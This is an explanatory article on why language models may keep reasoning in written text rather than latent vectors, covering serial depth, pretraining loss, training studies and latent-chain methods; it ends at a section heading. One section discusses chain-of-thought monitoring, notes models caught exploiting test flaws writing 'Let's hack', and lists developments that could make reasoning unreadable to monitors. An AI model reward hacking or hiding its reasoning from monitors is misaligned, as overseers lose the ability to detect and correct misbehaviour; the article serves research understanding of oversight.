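# Pretraining on human-written text as an advantage for reasoning in language

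## Written reasoning, latent reasoning and the argument from pretraining

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps before they answer. This is called written reasoning, or chain of thought. The steps are ordinary text, which the model produces piece by piece and reads back as it goes. Some researchers have built models that do part or all of this intermediate work in their internal numbers without writing it down, which is called latent reasoning. Nobody knows yet which of the two the strongest models will rely on in the long run. One of the main reasons to expect text to last is that language models learn from an enormous body of human writing, which includes many examples of people reasoning in steps, while no one has a comparable record of correct internal states to train them on.

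### How a model computes, and why writing helps

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words drawn from a fixed vocabulary, often of around 100,000. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers have the model predict each token in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The result is the base model, which later stages of training turn into an assistant or a problem solver.

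A language model predicts each token in one forward pass. It turns every token in the text so far into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes these hidden vectors through a stack of layers that each alter them. The layers do this partly through attention, which lets the vector at one position draw on the vectors at earlier positions. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, adds it to the text and begins the next pass. Nearly all frontier models use this design, called the transformer.

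A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can do in sequence in a single pass. Rauno Arike of the research group Aether, in *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* (2025), counts 94 layers in Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, with five serial operations in each, for a total of 470. A transformer also does a lot of work in parallel, but that doesn't help with a long chain of dependent steps. Suppose a puzzle has fifty steps, each needing the result of the one before, and each step takes the model ten layers. A 94-layer model can finish only nine steps before it has to answer. If the model can write, it puts its intermediate result down as text, and the next pass starts at the first layer with that result among its inputs. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues make the general point in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that a transformer's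 written chain of thought is the only route by which information gets from later layers back to earlier ones.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, quantifies this limit. It defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through something a person could read, such as a token. It breaks the network into elementary operations on at most two numbers each, so adding n numbers takes about log₂ n steps (add them in pairs, then add the pairs, and so on). A transformer with L layers, T tokens of text and vectors of D numbers then has a depth that grows in proportion to L × (log T + log D). For Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model worked through by hand, the upper bound is 4,370 + 8 × log₂ T. Doubling the length of the text adds only eight steps to more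 than four thousand, so a longer prompt barely raises the bound. For the largest, Gemma 3 27B, the bound is 11,662 at its full text length. Complexity theory gives reason to think limits of this kind matter. Under widely believed conjectures, no shallow circuit can solve some problems that an ordinary step-by-step program solves quickly, including a standard form of planning under uncertainty.

Writing out reasoning steps helps even small models. GPT-2 (2019) solved 16.5% of a set of school mathematics problems without written steps and 42.9% with them. Arike quotes these figures in a discussion of *On Recent Results in LLM Latent Reasoning* (2025), an earlier review of the field.

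### Two ways of reasoning without writing

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) proposed Coconut, the best-known latent chain. An ordinary transformer converts the vector from its final layer into a token. Coconut skips the conversion and feeds the vector back in as the next input. The model can do this several times in a row before returning to writing.

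A looped model still generates text one token at a time, but it does more computation before each token. In Huginn, the looped model that Arike reviews, a few opening layers convert the text into vectors, a middle block processes those vectors repeatedly, and a few closing layers turn the result into a token.

| | At one position | What goes back in, and where |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | all layers once → vector → choice of a token | the token, into the bottom of the stack, at the next position |
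| Latent chain | all layers once → vector | the vector itself, into the bottom of the stack, at the next position |
| Looped model | opening layers → middle layers, several times → closing layers → choice of a token | the vector, into the same middle layers, at the same position; then the token, at the next position |

The two latent forms differ a good deal in how much hidden reasoning they allow. In a latent chain, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues observe, an unreadable path can run up through the layers and then start again from the bottom, so it gets longer with every vector. A 94-layer model that produced 100 latent vectors in a row would pass through 9,400 layers without writing a word. The same model looped four times would pass through 376 layers before it had to write a token. A looped model can also reason in writing, with more computation behind each written step than it would have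 without looping.

Researchers often call latent reasoning "neuralese", but the term fits only its long, opaque forms. Arike's list sets the threshold at 10,000 heavy serial operations, such as matrix multiplications, with no text along the way. By that measure, a model like Qwen3-235B would have to run its whole stack of layers more than twenty times per token to qualify. There are also mixed designs, such as Huginn, which can start its loop at each token from the vector it finished with at the previous one and then behaves much like a latent chain.

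### How much a token carries

One argument for moving reasoning out of text is that text is wasteful. In *Worries about latent reasoning in LLMs*, Caleb Biddulph sketches the view of an imagined researcher who cares only about capability, and who objects that for every token that advances the solution, the model has to write a number of "glue" tokens such as "the" and "is". Hao and colleagues make the same complaint, and add that a few critical tokens require difficult planning while most only keep the prose coherent.

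The other complaint is that each token carries little information. A choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits. Real tokens carry less, because the preceding text makes some much more likely than others. A hidden vector contains thousands of numbers, each commonly stored in 16 bits. A vector of 4,000 such numbers holds 64,000 bits, nearly 4,000 times the token's maximum. The comparison comes from the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, which Arike's list quotes as the first argument for a move to neuralese. Quanta Magazine (2025) compared the loss of information to digitizing a photograph, which always removes some definition.

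That ratio overstates what a model stands to gain. It measures how much information a vector can hold, but a vector may use most of its capacity on distinctions that make no difference to the next step. Arike notes that the vocabulary may already divide the space of vectors into the bins that matter. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) examined two leading latent reasoning models and found that the latent steps were often unnecessary for the models' predictions, which is some evidence that existing systems leave capacity unused. Discreteness may even be useful, because a written "7" stays the same however often the model reads it back, whereas a small error in a vector can carry over into everything computed from it.

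The comparison also leaves out most of what a transformer remembers, as the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in a reply to Arike's review. A transformer keeps a store of the vectors it computes at every layer, and attention at later positions can search that store, which grows with each token written. So a model can write out a long list of intermediate results and later pick out the one it needs, whereas a single recurrent vector has to fit everything into a fixed space. Nostalgebraist called the argument hand-wavy, and it is weaker against Coconut, which runs on a transformer and keeps the same kind of store for its latent steps. But it still refutes the idea that a model reasoning in text has only 16.6 bits per step to work with.

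Depth is still limited, because the stored vectors from a high layer are available only to higher layers, and anything that has to go back to the bottom must go through a token. If latent reasoning has a large advantage, it more likely comes from longer chains of hidden steps than from the extra bits. Arike also raises a more general doubt about text. Paraphrasing the researcher Eric Drexler, Arike writes that it would be odd if the best language for machines that can use rich vectors consisted of symbols for human speech sounds.

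### The argument from pretraining

The case for text concerns where training starts and the disadvantages of a change, so it does not need to resolve that doubt.

1. Human-written text contains a great deal of reasoning set out in steps, in proofs, worked solutions, explanations and discussions of code.
2. In pretraining, each token of those steps is a target. The model gets a correction at every point along the way as well as at the answer.
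3. There is no comparable body of correct latent states, so nobody can train latent steps in the same direct fashion.
4. Converting a model that reasons in text to one that reasons in vectors takes further training, and the gain has to repay the expense.

Therefore written reasoning starts ahead, and a developer who wants to leave it must pay before seeing any benefit.

The researcher James Chua made the core of this argument in a comment on the LessWrong forum post *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*. Chua suggested that written reasoning might stay readable because developers and users want it to, and because natural language is a "pretty good local optima" to reason in. A local optimum is a solution that any small change makes worse, even if a better one exists further away. Chua wrote that most pretraining data is in natural language, and that a model can also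 learn from other models' written reasoning, which requires a shared medium. Chua also noted that models are bad at chaining several inferences within one forward pass, and saw this as an incentive against translating from English into hidden reasoning and back.

Arike credits Chua with the idea, calls it "the natural language sweet spot" and lists it first among seven arguments against a transition to latent reasoning. Arike also cites the missing corpus and the cost of retraining, and adds an argument based on how people use these systems. A model has to produce essays, emails and code, whatever form its reasoning takes. Translating its internal concepts takes extra work if they are far from human language, and keeping them in vectors gains little if they are close. The argument therefore depends on how far the best concepts for reasoning are from human ones, which Arike leaves open.

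The second premise depends on what the tokens meant in pretraining, not just on their being tokens. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise. It defines a point in a model's computation as "natural-language-rooted" if pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable output there (including code and images), if developers have not since enlarged the set of possible outputs, and if nobody has altered the model to treat those outputs as some other kind of data. Coconut fails the second condition because it allows arbitrary vectors. A model given new tokens that had no meaning in pretraining also fails it, even though all its outputs are tokens. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not stop a point from being natural-language-rooted, even when it makes the written steps hard to read. The definition is deliberately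 based on where the steps came from, so that it can be applied before training begins, and it does not guarantee that they will be readable afterwards.

An obvious reply to the third premise is that latent states may not need their own corpus. A developer could pretrain a recurrent model to predict the next token on the same text as everyone else, and let the hidden steps become whatever helps with that prediction. Arike answers that this would be slow. A transformer can process every position of a training text at once because the whole text is already available, but if each position needs the finished vector from the one before, the positions must be processed in order. This is a serious problem for latent chains, which have also been hard to train at scale for other reasons. It matters much less for looped models, which repeat their computation at each position separately and so can still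 process all positions in parallel. Looped models instead face another problem on the list, the trade-off between depth and latency. A deeper computation takes longer for each batch of data, and training runs rarely last more than six months, so the model gets through fewer batches. That is an ordinary engineering drawback, which a good enough result could justify. The argument from pretraining is therefore a good deal stronger against latent chains than against looped models.

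Arike also lists six arguments in favour of a transition. The most relevant to pretraining is that the training after it is growing. Arike wrote in 2025 that developers had until recently used about a hundred times as much computation on pretraining as on all later stages, but that the announcement of xAI's Grok 4 seemed to imply equal amounts. In the later stages, the training signal usually applies to a whole attempt rather than to each token, so latent steps are at no particular disadvantage. If those stages keep growing, the extra computation needed to pretrain a recurrent model, or to convert a transformer, becomes easier to justify. Arike also grants that neuralese is strictly more powerful in the limit, since a model with unlimited hidden computation could do anything a writing model does and use long hidden chains where they were more efficient. These points are relevant to how long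 a head start from pretraining lasts, but they do not contradict the four premises.

Some of the other evidence is weak. Arike treats the evidence from human thought as weak in both directions: Einstein reported thinking without words, and some people have no inner monologue, but most people think in words and find it useful to write things down. The absence of any neuralese model that worked at scale was better evidence when Arike wrote than it is now, because the architecture of GPT-6 Astra has since come into dispute. Sheffield and colleagues report that OpenAI's chief scientist has put that model's depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Arike came to no confident view, but was slightly more optimistic about transformers than a prediction market that gave a 47% chance that early transformative AIs would mainly use text.

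Readers who replied to the list on LessWrong argued both ways. One held that people have spent a long time making language complete and efficient for reasoning, so dropping it would bring no large gain. Another suggested that rigid logical operations are hard to represent in vectors, and that having to reason through tokens might help a model learn them. A third thought that a model able to read its own steps could find its mistakes and train on corrected versions. But another reader expected every AI company to adopt neuralese as soon as somebody showed that it gave meaningfully better capabilities. A participant in Chua's thread had similarly predicted that researchers would find within a few years that much more reinforcement learning turns written steps into "some alien optimized language", and that models can be trained to think in neuralese for better performance. Arike does not count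 the first outcome as neuralese, because the model would still be writing tokens.

### Why it matters that the steps are in words

Korbak and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, propose automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of intended misbehaviour. Models caught exploiting flaws in their tests have written things like "Let's hack". Monitoring works on hard tasks only if the model needs the written steps and the steps mean roughly what a human reader takes them to mean. The first condition follows from the limit on serial depth, and Korbak and colleagues attribute the second to a "natural language prior" learned in pretraining. They name four developments that could make monitoring less reliable. The first is reinforcement learning at much larger scale that rewards only right answers, which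 gives the model no incentive to keep its steps legible. The second is direct training on the steps to make them shorter or inoffensive, which may leave them a less faithful account of how the model reached its answer. The third is training the final answer to please people, which may also change the reasoning because the same weights produce both. The fourth is a change of architecture, because a model that reasons in a continuous latent space might not need to put any of its thoughts into words.

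## What human-written text teaches a model about reasoning

The corrections that a model gets in pretraining come from a loss, a number that training tries to reduce. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, give the standard formula:

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ₊₁ | y₁, …, yₜ), averaged over the training texts

The y's are the tokens of a text in order, θ stands for the model's weights, and p_θ is the probability the model gave the token that came next. The lower that probability, the more the token adds to the loss, from nothing at a probability of 1 to a large amount near 0.

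### The loss on one line of arithmetic

The table shows how a half-trained model might predict the rest of the line "24 × 17 = 240 + 168 = 408" once it has read the question, assuming each number and symbol is one token. The probabilities are invented, and the losses are their negative natural logarithms.

| Text so far | Next token | What the token carries | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
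| 24 × 17 | = | wording | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 24 × 17 = | 240 | reasoning: split 17 into 10 and 7, work out 24 × 10 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| 24 × 17 = 240 | + | mostly wording | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 24 × 17 = 240 + | 168 | reasoning: work out 24 × 7 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| 24 × 17 = 240 + 168 | = | wording | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 24 × 17 = 240 + 168 = | 408 | reasoning: add the two products | 0.30 | 1.20 |

The losses add up to about 6.1, and 5.8 of that comes from the three numbers. Tokens with higher loss also get larger corrections. Training raises the model's score for the right token in proportion to one minus the probability the model already gave that token, so the factor is 0.95 for 168 and 0.05 for the second equals sign. Wording that a model has mastered still takes computation to process, but it hardly changes the weights.

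The text also supplies the correct earlier steps. When the model predicts 408, the text before it reads "240 + 168", even if the model would have written 178 itself, so it trains on only that addition. If the line had read "24 × 17 = 408", the only target after the equals sign would have been the answer, and a wrong guess would not have shown which part of the calculation went wrong. Reinforcement learning on final answers has a similar drawback. In a latent chain, nobody knows which vector should take the place of 240. Some methods use text to supply the missing targets. For example, *CoLT* (2026), which trains models that handle both images and language, matches each latent vector to part of a written solution.

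The line between reasoning and wording is blurry. *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) proposed a test to separate them. Researchers pair each question with the solution to a different question, train a copy of the model on the mismatched pairs, and look for tokens in the correctly paired solutions that the copy predicts better after this training. These tokens count as boilerplate because they did not depend on the question. If the question 24 × 17 were paired with "310 + 62 = 372", the working for 31 × 12, the plus sign would still be easy to predict and the 310 would not. But 372 would still follow from 310 + 62, so the test can mistake a reasoning step for boilerplate if the step depends only on earlier steps. *Finding the Evidence* (2026) instead groups operators with numbers as mathematical content and has a separate category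 for words that steer an argument, such as "therefore", "assume" and "wait".

### How much of this text there is

Frontier developers rarely publish their training mixtures, but open maths collections give an idea of the scale. *DataOrchestra* (2026) puts the MegaMath collection at 371 billion tokens. About 279 billion of these come from web pages, according to *K2-V2* (2025), and the rest are maths-related code and synthetic text. OpenWebMath, a widely used collection from 2023, has 14.7 billion. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025), from NVIDIA and Boston University, describes a collection of 133 billion tokens with a higher-quality tier of 52 billion.

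Code is more plentiful. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) reports that The Stack v2 has about 900 billion tokens in more than 600 programming languages, and *UltraData-Code* (2026) mentions a successor, The Stack v3. A program lists operations in the order a computer must carry them out, and comments often explain the purpose of those operations. The Stack v2 also includes notebooks, which alternate explanation, code and output, and discussions in which programmers work out why something failed. Question-and-answer forums contain more such discussions. *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts* (2026) uses 60.5 million posts from Stack Overflow and a sister site.

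*Common Corpus* (2025) includes 281 billion tokens of scientific text in 19 million openly licensed documents. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model, describes a crawl of 238 million PDFs that started from academic sites and paper repositories, of which 108 million remained after filtering. FinePDFs has about 3 trillion tokens, according to *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* (2026), but it includes PDFs of every kind.

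These collections overlap, so adding their sizes would count some text more than once. They are also small beside general web text. One web collection in the training data of *daVinci-LLM* (2026) contributed 4.28 trillion tokens, more than eleven times the whole of MegaMath. None of these figures is a count of reasoning tokens alone, because maths pages also contain definitions, bare results and exercises without solutions.

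Dedicated collections of proofs are tiny compared with Nemotron-CC-Math. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) lists NaturalProofs, from 2021, with 32,000 proofs. At a generous 1,000 tokens each, they would total 32 million tokens, about a four-thousandth of Nemotron-CC-Math. The same paper adds 380,292 questions and answers from 2,118 textbooks, some with proofs. Web pages contain many more proofs that nobody has separated out, but the amount of carefully argued mathematics is far smaller than the total sizes of math datasets suggest.

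### Why chains of small steps help

The limit on serial depth is one reason written steps improve answers. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, found another in the training text. Documents tend to be local, meaning each covers a few closely related things. An encyclopedia page on France gives its capital, and the page on Paris describes the city's climate, but few pages give the climate of France's capital. A model asked about that climate does better if it first writes that the capital is Paris, because it can then use two connections it has often seen.

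If A affects C only through B, then P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) × P(B | A), where the sum runs over the possible values of B. Prystawski and colleagues proved that estimating a probability through intermediate variables is less biased than estimating it directly when the variables form a chain and the learner sees only neighbouring pairs. Their idealised learner minimises its prediction error plus a penalty that pulls its estimates towards equal probabilities. When two variables never appear together, nothing counteracts the penalty, so the direct estimate gives each of the k possible values a probability of 1/k. For neighbours, the learner's estimate is a mixture of the true probabilities and equal probabilities. Chaining these mixtures gives an estimate of λp + (1 − λ)/k, where p is the true probability and λ lies between 0 and 1. The squared bias of that estimate is (1 − λ)² times that of the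 direct estimate.

They then trained small transformers on artificial data, drawing a million samples from each of ten networks of 100 on-off variables. Each variable depended on a few others in its network. A sample listed values for a handful of connected variables, in lines such as "X42=1". Certain strongly related pairs never appeared in the same sample, and the models were tested on estimating one member of such a pair from the other. Models that wrote out intermediate variables did clearly better than models that answered directly. This benefit almost disappeared when each sample showed nearly all the variables. It also required samples to group related variables, because models trained on groups of weakly related variables never learned reliable steps to chain together.

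A model trained on local data with written steps gave accurate estimates after about 120 million tokens. A model that answered directly needed more than three times as much training to do as well, even though its training data included the tested pairs. The first model did virtually as well when it chose the variables for its steps as when the researchers gave it an ideal list, even though its own choices fully accounted for the connection only about 70% of the time.

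This experiment supports the argument from pretraining, but it compared written steps with no steps, not with a latent chain. The intermediate variables all had names and values in the training text, so the models had been trained to write every one of them. A model using a latent chain would have had to learn its own representation of them. The worlds in the experiment were also very simple, with no abstract concepts, so it remains unclear how far real text works in the same way.

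### Which documents a model draws on

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and a sample of 5 million real pretraining documents of 512 tokens each. For each document, they estimated how much the probability of a given answer would change if that document had counted for more or less in training. They used an approximation called an influence function, because retraining the model without each document, though exact, would take far too much computation. They made these estimates for 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions per model. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line and simple equations.

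If a model had merely memorised solutions, the documents containing them should have ranked near the top. The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found answers to reasoning steps in lower-ranked documents, so the answers were not simply missing from the sample.

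The documents that influenced reasoning more often showed a method. Documents that explained how to calculate a slope, or contained code to do it, appeared in the larger model's top 100 for all 20 slope questions and in the smaller model's for 16. A document that helped with one question also tended to help with questions of the same type that used different numbers. Material from the Stack Exchange forums appeared near the top of the rankings ten times as often as expected by chance, and other code about twice as often. Code was also over-represented among the documents that made the right answers less likely, so more code is not necessarily better.

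The 5 million documents hold 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the models' training data. The models might therefore depend on rare documents outside the sample, although Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for arithmetic on small numbers. They left out the influence of later fine-tuning, and some of the similarity between questions came from the layout of the steps rather than the method. The study is still fairly direct evidence that models learn procedures from text and apply them to new numbers, though it covers only elementary mathematics.

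### Checking and backtracking

Solving a hard problem requires noticing mistakes and abandoning approaches that fail, as well as following known procedures. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, examined four such habits: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. They trained two small base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Both began at a similarly low level, but Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%. Qwen had shown all four habits more often than Llama before this training.

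To test whether the habits caused the difference, the researchers first trained Llama on a few model-written solutions that displayed them. Llama then matched or beat Qwen. Solutions that showed the habits but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones, while filler of the same length left Llama at around 30 to 35%. So the benefit came from the kind of steps in the examples, not from longer output or correct answers.

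Gandhi and colleagues searched 200,000 documents from two maths collections, OpenWebMath and FineMath, and found little checking or backtracking. They then selected documents that did contain these habits, had a model rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers, and trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of the result, less than a thousandth of the size of OpenWebMath. Llama then caught up with Qwen when both received the same reinforcement learning. Training on a control set in the same format but with few of the habits brought little improvement. Because a model rewrote the documents, the experiment did not test unaltered human text, but the habits came from the source documents.

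Later work has looked for these habits at earlier points in training. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from the company Essential AI, tested 40 partly trained versions of the open OLMo-2 models on six sets of problems. Each model was given a chain of reasoning that contained an error, followed by the word "Wait," to see whether it would recover. In 231 of the 240 combinations of model and problem set, the model corrected an error from another source at least once. In 154, it corrected at least one of its own. This is weak evidence, because a single success in a whole set was enough to count and the prompt hinted that something was wrong. The steady rise in accuracy with more pretraining is stronger evidence. Accuracy had an average correlation of 0.76 with the logarithm of the computation used. Without a hint, the behaviour is rare. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found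 it in about 0.6% of a pretrained model's answers to a standard set of maths problems.

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training of open models. After pretraining, OLMo-3 wrote it at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens. After mid-training, a later stage on more selective text, the rate was 4.03. The mid-training data included thinking traces, the long written reasoning that reasoning models produce. Reinforcement learning alone rarely introduced the word. In 18 runs on base models that lacked it, accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but the word stayed almost absent in 17.

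These results complicate the Countdown findings. Words such as "wait", the most familiar sign that a model is checking its work, seem to come mainly from traces that other models wrote rather than from ordinary human text. Models can also improve a great deal at mathematics without these words, although some of the measured gain came from testing a base model with prompts that suited it badly. But Kou and colleagues counted words, and a model can correct itself without writing "wait". Together with the OLMo-2 results, their findings suggest that pretraining on human text gives a model some ability to spot errors, and that later examples teach it to do so often and in a recognisable form.

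### What the text leaves out

The scarcity of backtracking in maths collections is part of a more general problem, because people usually publish a solution without the search that led to it. Xiang and colleagues describe the writing of a hard solution as a question q, then a series of thoughts z₁, …, z_K, then the steps s₁, …, sₙ and the answer. The training text contains all of these except the thoughts.

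One example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. It concerns a finite set of points, no three of them on the same line, and a line that rotates about one point until it meets another, which becomes the new pivot. The process then repeats forever. Contestants had to show that the starting point and line can be chosen so that every point serves as a pivot infinitely often. The solution takes a few sentences and requires no advanced knowledge. It begins with a line that splits the points into two roughly equal groups, but the reason for that choice becomes clear only later. Only a handful of the more than 600 contestants solved the problem. Those who did had experimented with the geometry, while many others tried standard tools that failed. The solution is widely available online, but with little discussion of why the other approaches fail.

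A model that reads this solution does get a target at the words about splitting the points, but nothing before them explains how anyone would think of it, so the model may learn the trick without learning how to find one. The arithmetic example also leaves out why 17 becomes 10 and 7, but the model can easily work that out in a single forward pass. Xiang and colleagues accept that written solutions to simple problems, such as school algebra, do show roughly how people solve them. *Data for Mathematical Copilots* (2024) similarly criticized mathematical datasets in general for recording results but including little about how mathematicians move between attempted proofs and counterexamples. Experts may also never put some of their judgements into words, such as a sense that one approach looks more promising than another.

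Because human-written text leaves out some of the writers' thoughts, pretraining on it gives reasoning in language a smaller advantage on hard problems, where a developer would most want one. Latent reasoning still has no better record to learn from, because nobody has stored the missing thoughts as vectors either.

Defenders of text can reply that it doesn't need to be a complete record of thought, as long as it supplies steps that a model can carry out one at a time and combine. A search consists largely of steps like trying a case, working out what follows, comparing the result with the goal, and dropping the case if it fails. Human text contains plenty of examples of each, though seldom in the order of a real search. The success of Gandhi and colleagues with a few million tokens suggests that a model that can already carry out the steps needs only modest help to combine them. The reply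 is weaker on how to choose the next step, because published solutions largely omit this and a model has to learn it from practice or other data.

Some of the benefit of pretraining for reasoning doesn't depend on human-written text. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) trained models on sequences generated by simple algorithms and found that certain kinds of sequences markedly improved particular skills in algorithmic reasoning. However, models learn nothing about the world from such sequences.

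In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the thinking that written text leaves out. They treat a web page as the compressed result of a longer process of thinking, and have a model infer the background knowledge and reasoning that might have led to each passage. These "latent thoughts" are ordinary sentences rather than vectors, so a model can learn them by predicting the next token as usual. The model learns to think before writing from training examples that put the thought before the passage, and to infer the thought behind a text from examples that put it after.

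Researchers continued pretraining a model with 1.1 billion weights on 480 million tokens of FineMath, using 8 billion training tokens for each method. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the model scored 5.7% after repeated training on the original text and 11.2% after training on 8 billion tokens of fresh maths text. It scored 19.4% when trained on versions of the original documents that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten to include reasoning steps, and 25.4% when trained with the inferred thoughts. These results support the complaint that human text leaves out much that would be useful to a learner. They also support the reply, because the missing material that helped the model was itself supplied as text.

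Some of the gain may have come from GPT-4o-mini's own knowledge, since it was a much stronger model than the one being trained. To reduce this dependence, Ruan and colleagues also had the small model generate its own thoughts. For each passage X, it wrote four candidate thoughts Z, and they sampled one with probability proportional to p(Z, X) / q(Z | X). The numerator is the probability of the thought and the passage together, and the denominator is the probability of writing that thought after seeing the passage. This weighting favours thoughts that are simple and make the passage easier to predict over ones that are merely obvious once the passage is known. They then trained the model on the chosen thoughts and repeated the process. The model improved for at least three rounds, although it had first learned the format from 240 million tokens of text annotated by GPT-4o-mini.

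## Why a chain of latent states is hard to train

Ruan and colleagues could train a model on the thinking behind a text because they had that thinking written out in sentences, and every word of a sentence is a training target. No document contains the vectors of a latent chain, so training has to shape them indirectly.

### The loss with and without written steps

Let x be a question, c₁, …, c_N the tokens of a written solution, and y the answer. A model that learns from the full solution minimises

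L_written = −Σᵢ log p(cᵢ | x, c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁) − log p(y | x, c₁, …, c_N)

Now put T latent vectors h₁, …, h_T in place of the written steps and check only the answer, which is called outcome supervision:

L_outcome = −log p(y | x, h₁, …, h_T)

With latent states, the loss no longer includes a sum over the reasoning steps, so the vectors affect it only through the answer. For 24 × 17, a model whose vectors hold 178 instead of 168 for the step 24 × 7 can have exactly the same loss as one whose vectors hold nothing useful.

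The training algorithm can still correct the vectors by working back from the answer to calculate the gradient, which is how much a small change to each vector would alter the loss. So one might hope that useful intermediate states would emerge by themselves, given enough questions and answers.

*What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Leong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on GPT-2 with an enlarged version of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The model solved 43.1% of the problems after training on written steps and 18.7% after training to answer immediately. When it was trained to use latent steps with only the final answer as supervision, the best version solved 18.3%, no better than answering immediately. The same network did much better with written steps, so its size alone doesn't explain the low score.

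Hao and colleagues had met the same obstacle with Coconut in 2024. Without written steps to guide it, their latent chain did worse than a model that answered immediately. It solved 14.4% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 16.5% for the other model. On ProntoQA, a set of true-or-false questions about invented categories, it scored 52.4%, close to chance, compared with 93.8%.

### Fading corrections, drift and shortcuts

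Chen and colleagues measured how much of the answer's gradient reached each of six latent steps and found that most of it went to the first. In older recurrent networks, the earliest steps usually get the least gradient, because they are furthest from the answer and the gradient shrinks on its way back. A latent chain in a transformer is different because attention lets the answer draw directly on every latent position. Chen and colleagues think the model comes to depend on the early vectors, so the later ones barely affect the answer and barely get corrected. The loss on unseen problems fell at first, then levelled off and rose again.

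The first layer of a pretrained model has only ever received embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens, and the layers above it learned to work from inputs of that kind. During training, the latent vectors also drifted away from the region where the embeddings of written reasoning lie. A flattened plot of 768-dimensional vectors shows this drift, which would be weak evidence by itself. But the researchers also trained a separate decoder to recover the written step from each latent vector, and it did badly on the models that had learned from answers alone.

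The decoder did worse towards the end of the chain with every method tested. Each step in a latent chain builds on the chain's own earlier vectors, rather than on the correct earlier steps a model has when it trains on text, so an error in the second vector carries into the third.

A model can also lower the outcome loss by learning surface cues that link questions to answers, without working through any steps. Training on written solutions makes these cues less useful, because a cue that gives away the answer doesn't help the model predict the steps that come before the answer.

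### Why the positions must wait for one another

An ordinary transformer trains on every position of a text in one forward pass, but in a latent chain each position depends on the vector computed at the one before. Hao and colleagues therefore need n + 1 consecutive forward passes to train on an example with n latent vectors, one for each vector and one for the text that follows.

Training on a chain of six vectors takes seven passes, which is tolerable, but longer chains soon become impractical. Written solutions to hard competition problems can run to more than 17,000 tokens, and a latent chain a tenth as long would need about 1,700 passes in sequence for each example. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) puts the usual length in existing methods at only around 10 latent tokens.

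Researchers have found a way to approximate the sequential computation. They run the whole text through the model once and save the last vector at every position. Then they run it again, this time giving each position the saved vector from its left-hand neighbour, and repeat. In symbols, if e_t is the embedding of the token at position t and h_t the vector the model produces there, the input on pass p is

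u_t⁽ᵖ⁾ = e_t + W · norm(h_{t−1}⁽ᵖ⁻¹⁾)

where W is a learned matrix and "norm" rescales the vector. Every pass is parallel. Each one carries information one position further along the text, so an exact result could take as many passes as there are positions, but *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) reports that two or three passes come close.

Training on a close approximation of the recurrence may not be enough. *The Temporal Residual* (Cai, Zhu and Arora, 2026) compared eight training recipes for a design of this kind. The model trained with two passes had the lowest loss of the eight models when measured with two passes, but the highest when measured with eight passes. In use, where a model computes the exact recurrence token by token, it was no more accurate than a standard model. A recipe with six passes, in which only the last two supplied gradients, did carry over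 to real use, but it took about 2.9 times as much computation per token as standard training.

Another way around the problem is to calculate the latent states in advance. In *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026) pair each input token with a state calculated from the predictions of an existing language model, which itself learned from text. Their model learns to predict both the next token and the next state, and all positions can train in parallel.

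Unlike Coconut, these designs, known as latent feedback, still produce a token at every position in ordinary use and pass the vector along with it. Training can therefore still correct every token, which avoids the missing step targets and most of the waiting.

### Coconut's staged recipe

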